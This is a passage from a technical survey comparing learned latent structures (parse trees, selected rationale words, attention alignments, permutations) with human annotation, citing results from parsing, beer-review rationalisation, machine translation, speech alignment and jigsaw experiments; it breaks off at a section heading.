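A model that scores low against a treebank may have learned different trees that are just as good, since a treebank records only one theory of syntax and linguists disagree about trees. Some evidence supports this. In Kemal and Lieck's grammar, 63% of the word strings have more than one valid tree. Their final models had an average F1 of 0.78 against the tree that generated each sentence but 0.98 against the closest valid tree, so nearly all of the apparent error came from predicting a different valid tree.

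Annotation schemes may matter for natural text as well. Shayegh and colleagues trained a parser on the Penn Treebank's trees and ran it on SUSANNE, a smaller English corpus with its own scheme. It scored 50.1%, where the best possible score for binary trees was 69.8%. The two corpora also differ in subject matter, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the change of scheme.

If a model has learned a grammar that differs from the treebank's, its trees should depend on the words and recur when the model is retrained. RL-SPINN fails the first test because it produces similar trees whatever the words are. ST-Gumbel's trees do depend on the words, but only half of their structure recurs across runs. Differences in settings between those runs don't explain this well, since SPINN-NC's settings varied in the same way and its self-F1 was 73.2%. The similarities between ST-Gumbel's runs are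 mostly that the trees are shallow and group pairs of words at the edges of the sentence. Its treatment of negation is the best candidate for a rule of its own, but that rule covers only a small part of any tree.

DIORA is harder to interpret because its runs agree with each other more than with the treebank. Of every 100 phrases in one run, about 74 also appear in another run and at most about 61 are in the treebank, so at least 13 recur in both runs but are missing from the treebank. These phrases could be the beginning of a different grammar or a side effect of using binary trees. Even the best possible binary trees have more than a quarter of their phrases outside the treebank, because they must split phrases that the treebank leaves flat. If every run splits "the old waiter" into "the" and "old waiter", the runs will agree on "old waiter", a phrase that is missing from the treebank but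 compatible with it.

Averaging the seven parsers' trees raised F1 by seven points over the best single parser, which is evidence against the parsers sharing a grammar that differs from the treebank's. If they shared one, averaging should have brought it out and lowered F1, or at least not raised it so much. The seven are not a neutral sample, though, because their developers checked them against annotated sentences and would probably have judged a parser that consistently followed another grammar to be a failure.

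Trees can also differ from the treebank's and be nearly as useful to a model. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of language model on the compound PCFG's trees and on the treebank's, then tested how often it picked the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the senators near the assistant are old" and the same sentence with "is". Accuracy was 70.0% with the compound PCFG's trees and 70.4% with the treebank's, even though the compound PCFG's trees had an F1 of only 60.1% against the treebank. With trees from PRPN, whose F1 was 47.9%, accuracy was 60.1%, no better than the 60.9% of an LSTM trained without trees.

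## Selected words compared with human annotation

Selected words are easier to check than parse trees, because linguists disagree about trees, but most readers would agree on which sentences of a beer review describe the smell. The usual test data come from the website BeerAdvocate, where reviewers rate a beer's appearance, aroma, palate and taste separately. A model must predict the rating for one aspect from the few words its selector keeps. For 994 reviews, annotators marked which aspects each sentence describes, and researchers use these marks only to score the selected words.

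### From sampled words to a fixed budget

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, set up this test. Their selector samples which words to keep. With *z*<sub>t</sub> equal to 1 if the selector keeps word *t*, the cost of a selection is

$$(\hat y-y)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

The first penalty is λ<sub>1</sub> times the number of words kept, and the second is λ<sub>2</sub> times the number of switches between keeping and dropping words. In "the waiter was not friendly", keeping "not friendly" requires one switch, while keeping "waiter" and "friendly" requires three. Lei and colleagues set λ<sub>2</sub> to twice λ<sub>1</sub>, so the total penalties are 4λ<sub>1</sub> and 8λ<sub>1</sub>. They trained the selector with the score-function estimator.

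People who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and ratings for two aspects correlate at 63.5% on average. A selector could therefore help predict aroma ratings accurately by picking remarks about taste. To discourage this, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings and trained on the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews where that prediction was furthest off. They dropped taste because its rating still correlated too strongly with the overall rating.

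*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the score function with HardKuma, a relaxation that can produce exact zeros and ones. For each word, it draws a number between 0 and 1 from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose two parameters come from the selector. It then stretches the range to, say, −0.1 to 1.1 and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With that range and both parameters at 0.5, 16% of draws end up at exactly 0, 21% at exactly 1, and the rest in between. The in-between draws supply the gradient, and a zero hides a word completely, even during training. The probability of a zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words can be calculated and the penalty adjusted until that number reaches a target.

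The table shows precision, the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects. The figures for random words are the shares of words that annotators marked, as reported in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025).

| Precision (%) | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
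|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures are impressive for models that never trained on a marked sentence, but they depend on careful tuning. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 model and came within two points of its precision on every aspect. But Guerreiro and Martins (2021) found in *SPECTRA* that score-function selectors tended to keep either the whole text or nothing. They had to make the selectors keep a fixed number of words, and even then the average F1 on beer reviews was at most 0.41.

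The paper's own selector, SPECTRA, avoids sampling. It scores each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then finds the best soft selection under a hard limit, set at 10% of the words for beer reviews. It is a version of SparseMAP, so it gives exact gradients and assigns most words a weight of exactly zero. On beer reviews, SPECTRA's F1 over five random seeds averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. HardKuma's averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0.00, in a run that kept no words, to 0.90. On hotel reviews, HardKuma scored higher, with 0.52 to SPECTRA's 0.37.

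HardKuma's prediction error hardly reflected these differences. Its squared error on beer reviews was between 0.016 and 0.020 in all five runs, including the one that selected no words, so someone choosing a run by prediction error could easily have picked that one. SPECTRA's squared error was between 0.016 and 0.019.

### What the annotators marked

The human annotations mark whole sentences, so every word in a marked sentence counts as correct, including "the" and the full stop. They can therefore show whether a selector found the right part of a review, but not whether it chose the right words there. For short selections, precision is a fairer measure than recall or F1. The annotated aroma reviews average 127 words, with about 20 in marked sentences, so even a perfect selection of ten words has a recall of only 50% and an F1 of 67%.

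*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven more varied datasets with human rationales. The inputs range from sentence pairs of about 16 words to clinical trial reports of almost 5,000. The marks cover whole sentences in most of the datasets and shorter spans in the film reviews. In several datasets, the original annotators marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so a selector loses precision when it finds equally good evidence elsewhere. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had all the evidence marked in some of the test data.

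People don't agree perfectly on these marks either. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority or with the existing marks, and found F1 scores from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. A model that scored 0.62 on the Wikipedia questions would agree with the reference about as well as a person does.

ERASER also scores whole spans. A predicted span matches a marked one if they share more than half of the words that appear in either. If the annotator marked "not friendly", then "was not friendly" matches, because the spans share two of three words. "Friendly" alone does not match, because the spans share one of two words, which is exactly half.

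On this collection, a version of Lei and colleagues' model trained only on labels had a word-level F1 of 0.000 on five of the seven datasets. On three of those five, its task performance was still within 0.01 of that of the same model trained with human rationales, which had a word-level F1 between 0.23 and 0.46.

The label-only model's F1 of 0.322 on film reviews is also worse than it looks, because keeping the entire review would have scored about 0.41. That estimate is based on how well random word scores did, which suggests that annotators marked roughly a quarter of the words. The model's span-level F1 was 0.012, so it selected scattered marked words but almost never a marked phrase.

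### Why it helps to model neighbouring words

Paulus and colleagues used the beer reviews to compare relaxations for subsets of exactly *k* words. They tried a simple encoder with one convolutional layer, which scores each word from a narrow window of text, and a larger one with three layers. The table gives precision for aroma, where choosing words at random would give about 16%.

| Precision (%) | Simple, *k* = 5 | Simple, *k* = 10 | Simple, *k* = 15 | Larger, *k* = 5 | Larger, *k* = 10 | Larger, *k* = 15 |
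|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 28.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 50.5 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| SoftSub | 27.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 43.0 |
| Euclidean | 25.8 | 32.9 | 29.0 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| Mixture entropy | 28.8 | 32.8 | 29.2 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 44.9 |
| Correlated | 63.1 | 53.1 | 45.5 | 67.9 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

The correlated relaxation, which adds a learned bonus for keeping two neighbouring words, has the highest precision in every column. With ten words and the simple encoder, it beats the Euclidean relaxation by 20 points and L2X by 28. With the larger encoder, these leads shrink to 7 and 16 points. The choice of regulariser makes little difference. The Euclidean and mixture-entropy relaxations never differ by more than three points, and the two other entropies give similar results.

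A likely reason for the simple encoder's large gain is that it can't identify which aspect many words refer to. In a review that Paulus and colleagues print, the beer "smells like wheat" and its taste "is of wheat". An encoder that uses little context may give both mentions similar scores. But "smells" is easy to recognise, and the neighbour bonus makes the words around it more likely to be selected. The larger encoder can use "smells" directly when it scores "wheat", so the bonus helps it less. At *k* = 10, adding the bonus to the simple encoder raised precision to 53.1%, and adding two layers instead raised it to 52.8%.

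Sentence-level annotation exaggerates this advantage. Suppose a selector assigns high confidence to two adjacent words in the aroma sentence and has to choose eight more. If it chooses their neighbours, all ten words may count as correct, although it chose eight of them only for their position. If it instead chooses eight other informative words from across the review, up to eight may count as errors.

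But correlated subsets also lowered the prediction error, which doesn't depend on the annotators' marks. With five words and the simple encoder, the squared error was 0.029 for correlated subsets and 0.035 or 0.036 for all the others, so the runs of neighbouring words carried more information about the rating. With fifteen words, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.024 for the correlated version and 0.025 for the Euclidean one, but precision still differed by more than 16 points.

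These precisions are far below the 95.1% that Lei and colleagues reported for aroma, even though 7% of a review is only about nine words. The two experiments used different networks and different rules for how many words to keep, so the gap can't be attributed to the gradient estimator.

### How a selector and predictor can settle on meaningless words

Ordinary training can produce the leakage described earlier, in which the selector passes on the label in code. Mo Yu and colleagues pointed this out in 2019, and it is usually called *degeneration*. The predictor comes to rely on any difference between the rationales for good and bad reviews, even a meaningless one, and the selector learns to make that difference more consistent. In an example that Liu and colleagues say they picked for effect, the selector kept only a full stop from a review that praised a beer's appearance, and the predictor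 still gave the correct label.

Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to a *sampling bias*. Full stops may be equally common in good and bad reviews, but the predictor trains only on what the selector passes on, and the selector can create a correlation that the data don't contain.

Suppose a dataset has 100 positive and 100 negative beer reviews, each with at least one full stop and one comma, and a selector may keep only one symbol per review. Because of its starting parameters, the selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. In the original data, a review with a full stop has a 50% chance of being positive, but 60% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews and 60% of the selected commas from negative ones. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive" and is right 60% of the time. The selector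 then lowers the loss by keeping full stops in positive reviews more often, so the split might move to 80 and 20. If it reaches 100 and 0, the predictor is always right, even though it receives only punctuation.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless text. They trained a selector with the sole aim of keeping about 10% of each aroma review, regardless of its label, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the fragments. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a selector creates correlations in practice.

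Their remedy gives better evidence. It adds an *attacker*, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. In the example, the attacker would keep full stops from negative reviews, and the predictor would call them positive. Training then alternates between two steps:

- The attacker learns to pick words that flip the predictor's answer.
- The predictor learns to give even odds on the attacker's words, while it and the main selector continue their normal training.

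Once a full stop is equally likely to indicate a positive or a negative review, the selector gains nothing by keeping it. A phrase such as "smells wonderful" is harder to attack because few negative reviews contain it.

The attacker flipped the label very often without the even-odds training, but only around 50% of the time with it, the same as random guessing. Some of the early successes may have been legitimate, since a review can praise the smell and complain about the taste, and the attacker could pick the complaint. Liu and colleagues show that such mixed reviews should not ruin the predictor. Even if a positive phrase were as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and the attacker always chose it from the negative ones, the predictor would still be 75% confident that the phrase is positive.

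The next table gives F1 against the marked sentences when the selectors keep about 10% of the words. Folded rationalisation (FR), an earlier defence against degeneration, uses a shared encoder for the selector and predictor. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model. They either showed it two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the labels, without controlling how many words it picked.

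| F1 (%) | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard selector and predictor | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Standard, with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 |
| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 |
| FR, with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 50.4 |

Adding the attacker raised F1 in all 24 text comparisons, usually by two to five points. These covered three beer aspects at three selection rates and three hotel aspects at one. Each text result comes from a single random seed, and HardKuma's range from 0.00 to 0.90 shows how much a seed can matter, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one. On two graph datasets, Liu and colleagues averaged over five seeds and found gains of one to four points, about the size of the standard deviations.

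The annotated beer reviews are also poorly suited to detecting this kind of cheating. Only 62 of the 2,618 annotated examples across the three aspects are negative, so the scores barely reflect which words the selector keeps from negative reviews.

At a selection rate of about 10%, the better Llama version was ahead of both attacker models on three of the six datasets and behind them on the other three. Its lead on appearance comes partly from the limit on how many words the selectors could keep, since annotators marked almost 19% of the words there. When FR with the attacker could keep 20%, its F1 was 82.7%. Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current language models, so these results are little evidence of how well those would do.

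### Scoring words without hiding the rest

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the risk of a private code by training the classifier on the full text. In the same pass, the model gives each word a score between 0 and 1 for each class. To train the scores, the method runs the model on two more versions of the text, one with the low-scoring words faded into blank padding and one with the high-scoring words faded. If the scores are good, the model can recognise the class when the low-scoring words are faded but not when the high-scoring words are. These extra passes never update the classifier, so it can't learn a code from the selected words.

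The scores come from a formula that favours phrases over single words. The model gives word *i* a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and a spread *s*<sub>i</sub>, and the score of word *j* is

$$m_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-(i-j)^2/s_i}\Big).$$

In "the waiter was not friendly", suppose "friendly" has a weight of 4 and a spread of 2, while every other word has a weight of −2 and almost no spread. "Friendly" then scores 0.98 and raises "not" from 0.12 to 0.60, but "was" only to 0.19. The formula comes from an earlier method, MaRC, which Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) describe in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. MaRC fits a separate set of weights to each text for an already trained classifier. It is designed to select phrases because "good" can mean the opposite after "not", so an explanation should include the context.

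Brinner and Zarrieß tested self-training on ERASER's film reviews. They averaged F1 over selections of 5% to 95% of the words, in steps of 5%, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.67.

| Film reviews | Word F1 | Span overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.326 | 0.061 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.449 | 0.113 |
| MaRC | 0.404 | 0.181 |
| Self-training | 0.466 | 0.203 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.514 | 0.144 |

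Self-training improved word F1 only slightly over the ordinary selector and predictor but nearly doubled the span score. Much of the span gain probably comes from the formula, since MaRC also uses it and did well on spans. The model trained on human rationales scored lower on spans because its training marks were less extensive than the test marks. On abstracts from invasion biology, self-training had a larger lead in word F1, at 0.362 to 0.286. Separate scores for each class help there because a paper can address several hypotheses at once.

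Because the classifier reads every word, a word with a low score may still have affected the prediction. Agreement with annotators can't rule this out. DeYoung and colleagues point out that such agreement measures plausibility and doesn't establish which words the model relied on. In their film-review experiment, attention weights agreed with the annotators better than scores from LIME, which explains a prediction by testing altered copies of the input. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting those with the highest attention weights.

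Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Brinner and Zarrieß note that their rationales need not match human ones when the model reasons differently from people. If a classifier of film reviews actually relied on full stops, a faithful rationale would consist of full stops and agree poorly with the human annotation.

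## Learned alignments compared with reference alignments

Several of the best-known studies of latent alignment report only how well the model translated or classified, and never compared its alignments with a reference. Such a comparison should be easier for alignments than for parse trees, because bilingual annotators can mark which word translates which, and the original arrangement of a scrambled picture is known.

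### Averaging positions or choosing one

An attention layer gives every input position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Soft attention* averages the vectors at those positions and makes one prediction from the average. A model that treats the alignment as a latent variable makes a separate prediction from each position and averages the predictions. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) explain in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* that the two methods can give different predictions even when their weights are identical.

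Suppose a model is translating "serveur aimable" ("friendly waiter") and gives each French word a weight of 0.5. The candidates for the next English word are "waiter", "host" and "friendly". The exponentials of their scores are 16, 8 and 1 from "serveur" alone, and 1, 8 and 16 from "aimable" alone.

| Probability of the next word | waiter | host | friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "serveur" alone | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
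| From "aimable" alone | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Latent alignment | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Soft attention | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the output layer is linear, averaging the vectors also averages the scores, which turns 16 and 1 into 4 but leaves 8 unchanged. Soft attention therefore gives "host" the highest probability, although it is not the best translation of either word. The two methods differ less as the weights become more uneven. With a weight of 0.9 on "serveur", the probability of "waiter" is 0.58 with a latent alignment and 0.57 with soft attention.

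With a latent alignment, we can also update the weights after seeing the output word, which gives the *posterior* alignment. If that word is "waiter", Bayes' rule raises the weight of "serveur" from 0.50 to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Soft attention makes only one prediction, so its weights can't be updated this way.

### Alignment error rate

Annotators of translated sentences usually mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. With *A* for the predicted links, *S* for the sure ones, and *P* for the sure and possible ones together, the *alignment error rate* (AER) is

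$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}.$$

Suppose the reference has four sure links and two possible ones. A model predicts five links, of which three are sure, one is possible and one is wrong. Its AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 22%. If all the reference links are sure, AER is 1 − F1.

In *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022) measured AER in ten translation directions. They forced each model to produce the reference translation, so that its links and the annotators' links were between the same words. Their main baseline, GIZA++, is an older statistical tool that builds on IBM Model 1 and learns the alignment as a latent variable. The table shows results for five of the ten directions.

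| AER (%), lower is better | German→English | English→French | Romanian→English | English→Hindi | Japanese→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIZA++ | 18.9 | 7.3 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 41.8 |
| Attention while choosing the word | 32.4 | 24.0 | 37.3 | 49.1 | 62.2 |
| Attention one step later | 20.0 | 14.7 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Trained aligner, without the output word | 23.4 | 14.0 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 52.7 |
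| Trained aligner, with the output word | 15.5 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 41.2 |

Ordinary attention was worse than GIZA++ in all ten directions. AER is about 12 points lower on average when attention is taken one step later, after the word just produced has been fed back into the network. The same effect appeared in the French example, where the alignment became much clearer once "waiter" was part of the input.

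The trained aligners are a small layer added to a frozen translation model. Their training labels came from the model's own delayed attention, combined over both directions, so they needed no human alignments. Giving this layer the output word lowered AER by 4.0 to 11.5 points, and the aligner then beat GIZA++ in seven of the ten directions. It used only the translation so far, whereas GIZA++ uses both complete sentences.

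*Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019) found no meaningful alignments in the attention of the first layers and much better ones in higher layers. In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (2019), averaged attention had an AER of 55.4% from English to French, and adding an alignment layer reduced it to 26.0%. Ghader and Monz's *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) concluded that attention also captures useful information other than which word translates which. A high AER therefore doesn't mean that the network translates badly, but it does make raw attention a poor guide to word alignment. Neural networks can align words if they are built to, and *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) describes one that shares most of its parameters with a translation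 model.

### Better translations from latent alignments

Deng and colleagues tested whether a latent alignment improves translation from German to English. All their models had the same architecture and number of parameters at test time. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation, and entropy measures how widely the model spreads its alignment weights.

| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Alignment entropy |
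|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Latent alignment, exact sum | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention, all positions | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention, all positions | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Variational attention, one sample | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 |

*Hard attention* also treats the alignment as latent, but it maximises the average of the log-probabilities instead of the logarithm of the average probability. In the French example, the loss for "waiter" is −log 0.34 = 1.08 with the exact objective and 1.83 with hard attention's, which heavily penalises the poor prediction from "aimable". The easiest way to avoid such penalties is to put nearly all the weight on one position, which fits the very low entropy in the table. This version computed the average over all positions exactly, so sampling noise can't explain the poor result.

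*Variational attention* adds a second network that reads both complete sentences, including the word to be predicted, and proposes an alignment. Training rewards proposals that make the correct word likely and penalises the distance between the proposals and the translation model's own attention weights. The second network is not needed at test time. On a larger English–German dataset, variational attention scored 24.98 BLEU, compared with 24.10 for soft attention.

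On questions about images, the exact sum again beat soft attention, 60.3 to 58.9, but both variational versions scored below soft attention.

These scores all measure task performance. Deng and colleagues show a few alignments, including one in which the second network corrects the links for "actually" and "violent", but they don't report alignment error rate (AER). Low entropy can't replace AER, because hard attention had the lowest entropy and the worst BLEU of the models in the table.

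### Spelling, pronunciation and strict order

Exact sums are cheaper for short strings of characters. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, used the factorised sum described earlier, in which each output symbol chooses its input position independently. They trained networks to pronounce English words, to write names in another script (in 11 language pairs), and to inflect words in 51 languages. These are the results for their larger networks:

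| Method | Pronunciation: word error (%) | Names: accuracy (%) | Inflection: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 28.6 | 40.5 | 92.2 |
| Latent alignment, exact sum | 28.2 | 41.1 | 93.6 |
| Latent alignment, score function | 29.7 | 36.9 | 92.8 |
| Monotonic, with fixed alignments | 29.9 | 40.1 | 92.8 |

The models in the first three rows have the same number of parameters. On two of the tasks, latent alignment lost its entire advantage over soft attention when it was trained with the score function estimator, so the choice of estimator mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

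An alignment is *monotonic* if it never moves backwards through the input. The monotonic model in the table did worse than the exact sum, even though alignments in these tasks are almost always monotonic. In *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, Wu and Cotterell (2019) suspected that it did worse because another tool had fixed its alignments, and training couldn't correct them. They kept the alignment latent but set the probability of every backward move to zero. Each choice then depends on the previous one, but a dynamic program still computes the exact sum. Without adding parameters, this raised inflection accuracy from 93.8% to 94.4% and lowered the word error rate in pronunciation from 29.2% to 29.0%.

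Neither study scored the alignments against a reference, but Wu and colleagues counted how often links with a weight above 0.1 crossed. On one pronunciation dictionary, links crossed in 103 of 113,438 words with the latent alignment and 320 with soft attention, although neither model had to keep the links in order. The latent-alignment model got 64% of its 103 words with crossed links wrong, compared with 15% of the other words. The alignments therefore look sensible, but two monotonic alignments can still link the same sound to different letters.

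### Speech

A recording and its transcript run in the same order, and phoneticians can mark when each sound begins and ends. The Montreal Forced Aligner uses a classical statistical model with a latent alignment, which it learns from transcribed recordings without hand-marked boundaries. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) reports mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds on four benchmarks in English, Japanese and Korean. This is probably the clearest case of a latent alignment that matches human annotation, but the aligner also has a pronunciation dictionary, so it doesn't have to learn which sounds to look for or their order.

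Neural aligners have not clearly overtaken classical ones. *Fully Differentiable Neural Forced Alignment via Soft Dynamic Programming* (2026) acknowledges that classical aligners often place boundaries more accurately than neural systems, and attributes this to a mismatch between what speech recognisers are trained for and what alignment requires. The aligner in *Multilingual Word-Level Forced Alignment with Self-Supervised Representations and Learned Dynamic Programming* (2026) beat the Montreal Forced Aligner on English speech with hand-marked word times. On languages absent from its training, it did better only when the evaluation tolerated errors of 50 milliseconds or more.

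*Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) also uses a task score to compare several ways of aligning text with sound. It transcribes the generated speech and counts the wrong words. Ordinary attention made some samples unintelligible, and a monotonic alignment trained with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax had the fewest errors.

### Sorting, jigsaws and worm neurons

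Mena and colleagues knew the correct permutation in their experiments, so they could score the learned one directly. They trained a sorting network on scrambled lists paired with the same lists in order. After training on numbers between 0 and 1, it made a mistake in 1% of lists of 120 numbers, whereas an earlier recurrent network had made mistakes in 90% of lists of 15. But when the numbers lay between 1000 and 1001, the new network got every list of 80 wrong.

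For jigsaws, they cut pictures into squares and trained the network to minimise the pixel difference between its reassembled picture and the original.

| Pieces in the wrong place (%) | Handwritten digits | Faces | Varied photographs | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 75 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 3 | 26 | 89 |
| 4 × 4 | 45 | 10 | – | 94 |
| 5 × 5 | 45 | 21 | – | 96 |
| 6 × 6 | 59 | – | – | 97 |

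In puzzles of 3 × 3 pieces or more, the network misplaced a larger share of pieces for digits than for faces, even though the digits look simpler. This is because many digit pieces are completely black. Swapping two black pieces changes the permutation but not the picture, so the loss can't determine where each belongs. The pixel error stayed low even when most pieces were counted as misplaced. As with the closing brackets in ListOps, part of the measured error doesn't reflect real mistakes.

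The sorting and jigsaw networks output one permutation for each input and used noise mainly as a training aid. In the neuron experiment, the permutation was a random latent variable, and the task was to match recorded activity to the named neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. When 40% of the neurons were already identified, Gumbel-Sinkhorn was 97% accurate on the easier version of the task and 96% accurate on the harder one. With only 10% identified, the one-to-one constraint did not make up for the missing information, and accuracy fell to 44% and 26%, slightly above the 39% and 21% of an earlier relaxation.

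*Learning Permutation from Structure Without Supervision* (2026) learns latent permutations from losses on the reordered output and adapts the temperature of Gumbel-Sinkhorn to the entropy of the soft matching. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) points out a problem in scoring such models, which is that two common ways to get a hard permutation can disagree. Suppose the soft matching has the rows (0.40, 0.60, 0), (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) and (0.35, 0, 0.65), with the zeros standing for tiny values. Choosing the permutation with the largest sum of entries swaps the first two items, because the swap sums to 1.50 and leaving everything in place sums to 1.45. Rounding the noisy scores instead is equivalent to choosing the largest product, which leaves everything in place (0.104, compared with 0.098 for the swap). Permutation accuracy can therefore depend on which method is used,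 even when the trained network is the same.

### Pairs of sentences and documents

The evidence is weakest for alignments between two texts in the same language. *SparseMAP* (Niculae, Martins and colleagues, 2018) describes two replacements for the soft attention in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The *sequential* alignment uses learned preferences for how far to move between neighbouring words, and the *matching* alignment averages a few one-to-one matchings.

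| Alignment | MultiNLI accuracy (%) | Word pairs used (%) | SNLI accuracy (%) | Word pairs used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 76.05 | 100 | 86.52 | 100 |
| Sequential | 75.54 | 13 | 86.62 | 19 |
| Matching | 76.13 | 8 | 86.05 | 15 |

The structured alignments are much sparser and so easier to read, but the accuracies are too close to show that any of the three is better. The paper examines the alignments themselves only through one printed example. The follow-up, *LP-SparseMAP* (2020), also illustrates its alignments with an example.

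*Rationalizing Text Matching* (Swanson, Yu and Lei, 2020) lets the user fix the number of links. To link exactly two of five sentences in one document to two of five in another, the method adds three dummy sentences to each side and finds the one-to-one matching of the resulting eight with the lowest total penalty. Linking two real sentences carries a penalty, but linking a real sentence to a dummy does not. Three real sentences on each side are therefore matched to dummies, and the remaining two pairs are the alignment. Sinkhorn's algorithm makes the procedure trainable. When the task was to find similar forum posts, the top result was correct 87.8% of the time with two links per pair of posts, compared with 88.0% for soft attention, which used 23 links per pair.

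Swanson and colleagues compared their output with human annotation, but the annotators had marked words or sentences, not links, so a model that selected the right words and paired them wrongly would get a perfect score. On sentence pairs, the word-level F1 was 27.8% with two links, 39.8% with three and 35.4% with four, while the best attention model scored 36.5%. On reading comprehension, the best version with a fixed number of links scored 37.3%, compared with 21.3% for attention.

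Eight people also rated 270 examples from the forum posts, the closest the study came to judging the links. They found the attention models' links more relevant but more repetitive, and preferred the two-link model overall.

### Why order and one-to-one rules should help

There are about 10<sup>26</sup> ways to link each word of a twenty-word sentence to a word in another sentence of the same length. About 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> of these alignments are monotonic and 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> are one-to-one. By comparison, a single twenty-word sentence has about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> possible trees. Each correct link also narrows the choice for the others. For example, in a monotonic alignment, once a word is linked to the seventh word of the other sentence, later words cannot be linked to the first six.

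Feedback probably matters more than the number of options. A network that spells or translates gets a training signal for every output symbol, as did the grammars that learned by predicting words, and choosing the wrong input position usually makes the correct symbol less likely. This would explain why the pronunciation models learned nearly monotonic alignments even without the constraint.

The constraint also has to hold for the data. In "short sentence" and "phrase courte", the correct links cross, so a monotonic model would align the words wrongly. Wu and colleagues give an example from the Micronesian language Pingelapese, where "mejr" becomes "mejmejr" and the alignment has to return to the start of the word. GIZA++ has a milder preference, which makes the position of each link depend on the previous one. Its AER is 7.3% from English to French but 35.9% from English to Hindi, where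 the verb comes last, although the Hindi training set was larger. Part of that gap comes from the annotation, because most links in the French reference are marked as merely possible, and omitting those is not counted as an error.

The evidence that these constraints improve recovery is indirect. Wu and Cotterell trained the same network with and without the monotonic constraint but scored only its output strings. Mena and colleagues scored the permutations but never removed the one-to-one constraint from their own network. A direct test would train the same network with and without the constraint and score the learned structure, as the experiment with ten moving points did for trees.

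## Tests of whether predictions rest on the structure shown

A simple argument that selected words are a faithful rationale is that the predictor receives nothing else, so its prediction must rest on them. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call such explanations faithful by construction, however complex the predictor is.

The argument is right about which words reach the predictor, but it doesn't account for leakage, in which the choice of words itself carries information. Training can produce leakage through degeneration, and the clearest demonstration comes from images.

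### A digit classifier that needs one pixel

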